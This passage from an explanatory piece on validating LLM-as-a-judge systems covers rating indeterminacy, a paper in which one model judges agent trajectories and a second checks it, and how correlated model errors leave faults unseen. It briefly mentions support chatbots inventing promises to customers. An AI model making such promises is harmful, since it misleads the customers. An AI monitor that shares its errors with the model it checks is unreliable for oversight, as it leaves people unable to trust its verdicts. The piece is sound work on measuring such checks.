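| Judge A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Judge A exactly matches people's underlying views of the case, but Judge B matches their forced answers, so an ordinary validation would favour Judge B. Collecting more forced answers wouldn't help, because $f$ is unknown. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can't reveal raters' underlying views even if the raters never make mistakes. The remedy is to let raters select every answer they find defensible, or to add a "maybe" option that means both answers are defensible. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports that standard validation can choose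 a judge that performs as much as 31% worse than the one chosen with these fuller ratings.

In the simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option selected judges as good as those selected with three forced ratings. A single rating differed from the decision of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. That figure is probably much too high for the shop, because the simulations made every possible mixture of opinions equally likely, whereas most support conversations contain either an obvious invented promise or none.

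The judge can keep answering yes or no, as long as the manager marks the debatable labels and reports how much they affect the judge's measured precision. If she could reasonably have accepted five of the 18 flags she rejected, the precision is 55% with her original labels and 68% with those five accepted. A wide gap between the two figures is a reason to define the behaviour more precisely.

### Two models that agree

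A second model can check every conversation overnight, which makes it a tempting substitute for a second person. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used GLM-5.2 both to generate training examples in which an agent delegates work to other agents and to judge them. The judge accepted 2,871 of 4,413 trajectories. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, checked a random 100 of the 4,413 and reached the same overall decision as the judge on 91. The validation used no human labels.

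The paper describes the comparison as a measure of sensitivity to the choice of judge model, which is accurate. It then says that the result supports using the judge as a filter, which needs more than agreement. On the nine trajectories where the models disagreed, exactly one of them was wrong. On the other 91, both were right or both were wrong, and the comparison can't show which. If $d$ is the share of disagreements and $s$ the share of cases on which both are wrong, then

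$$\text{average error rate} = \frac{d}{2} + s.$$

The 91% agreement therefore means that the models' average error rate on this sample is at least 4.5%, but it puts no useful upper limit on that rate. If the two models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each is wrong about 4.7% of the time. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models on a different task, each is wrong about 12% of the time. Only labels from a source other than the two models can show which estimate is closer.

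The paper has better evidence for the filter elsewhere. Agents trained on randomly chosen examples did worse than agents trained on examples chosen by the judge's verdicts. The verdicts therefore contain useful information, although the comparison doesn't measure how many bad examples the judge let through.

The study of sentence pairs compared models with people directly. Faulty pairs were rare, and the model validators each found only 9% to 20% of them, while one person found 47%. A panel of three models flagged 1.7% of the pairs and had an accuracy of 94.9%, compared with the person's 86.9%. A manager who chose a checker by accuracy would replace the person with the panel and miss most of the faults that the person found.

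A second model can still help her decide which conversations to read. Suppose it flags 30 of the 917 that the shop's judge cleared. If she reads all 30, each miss she finds counts once instead of 15 times. But if the two models' misses overlap as much as Hossain and colleagues' results suggest, the second model will catch only about two of the judge's five misses. The other three will be among the 887 conversations that both models cleared, so she also has to read a random sample of those.
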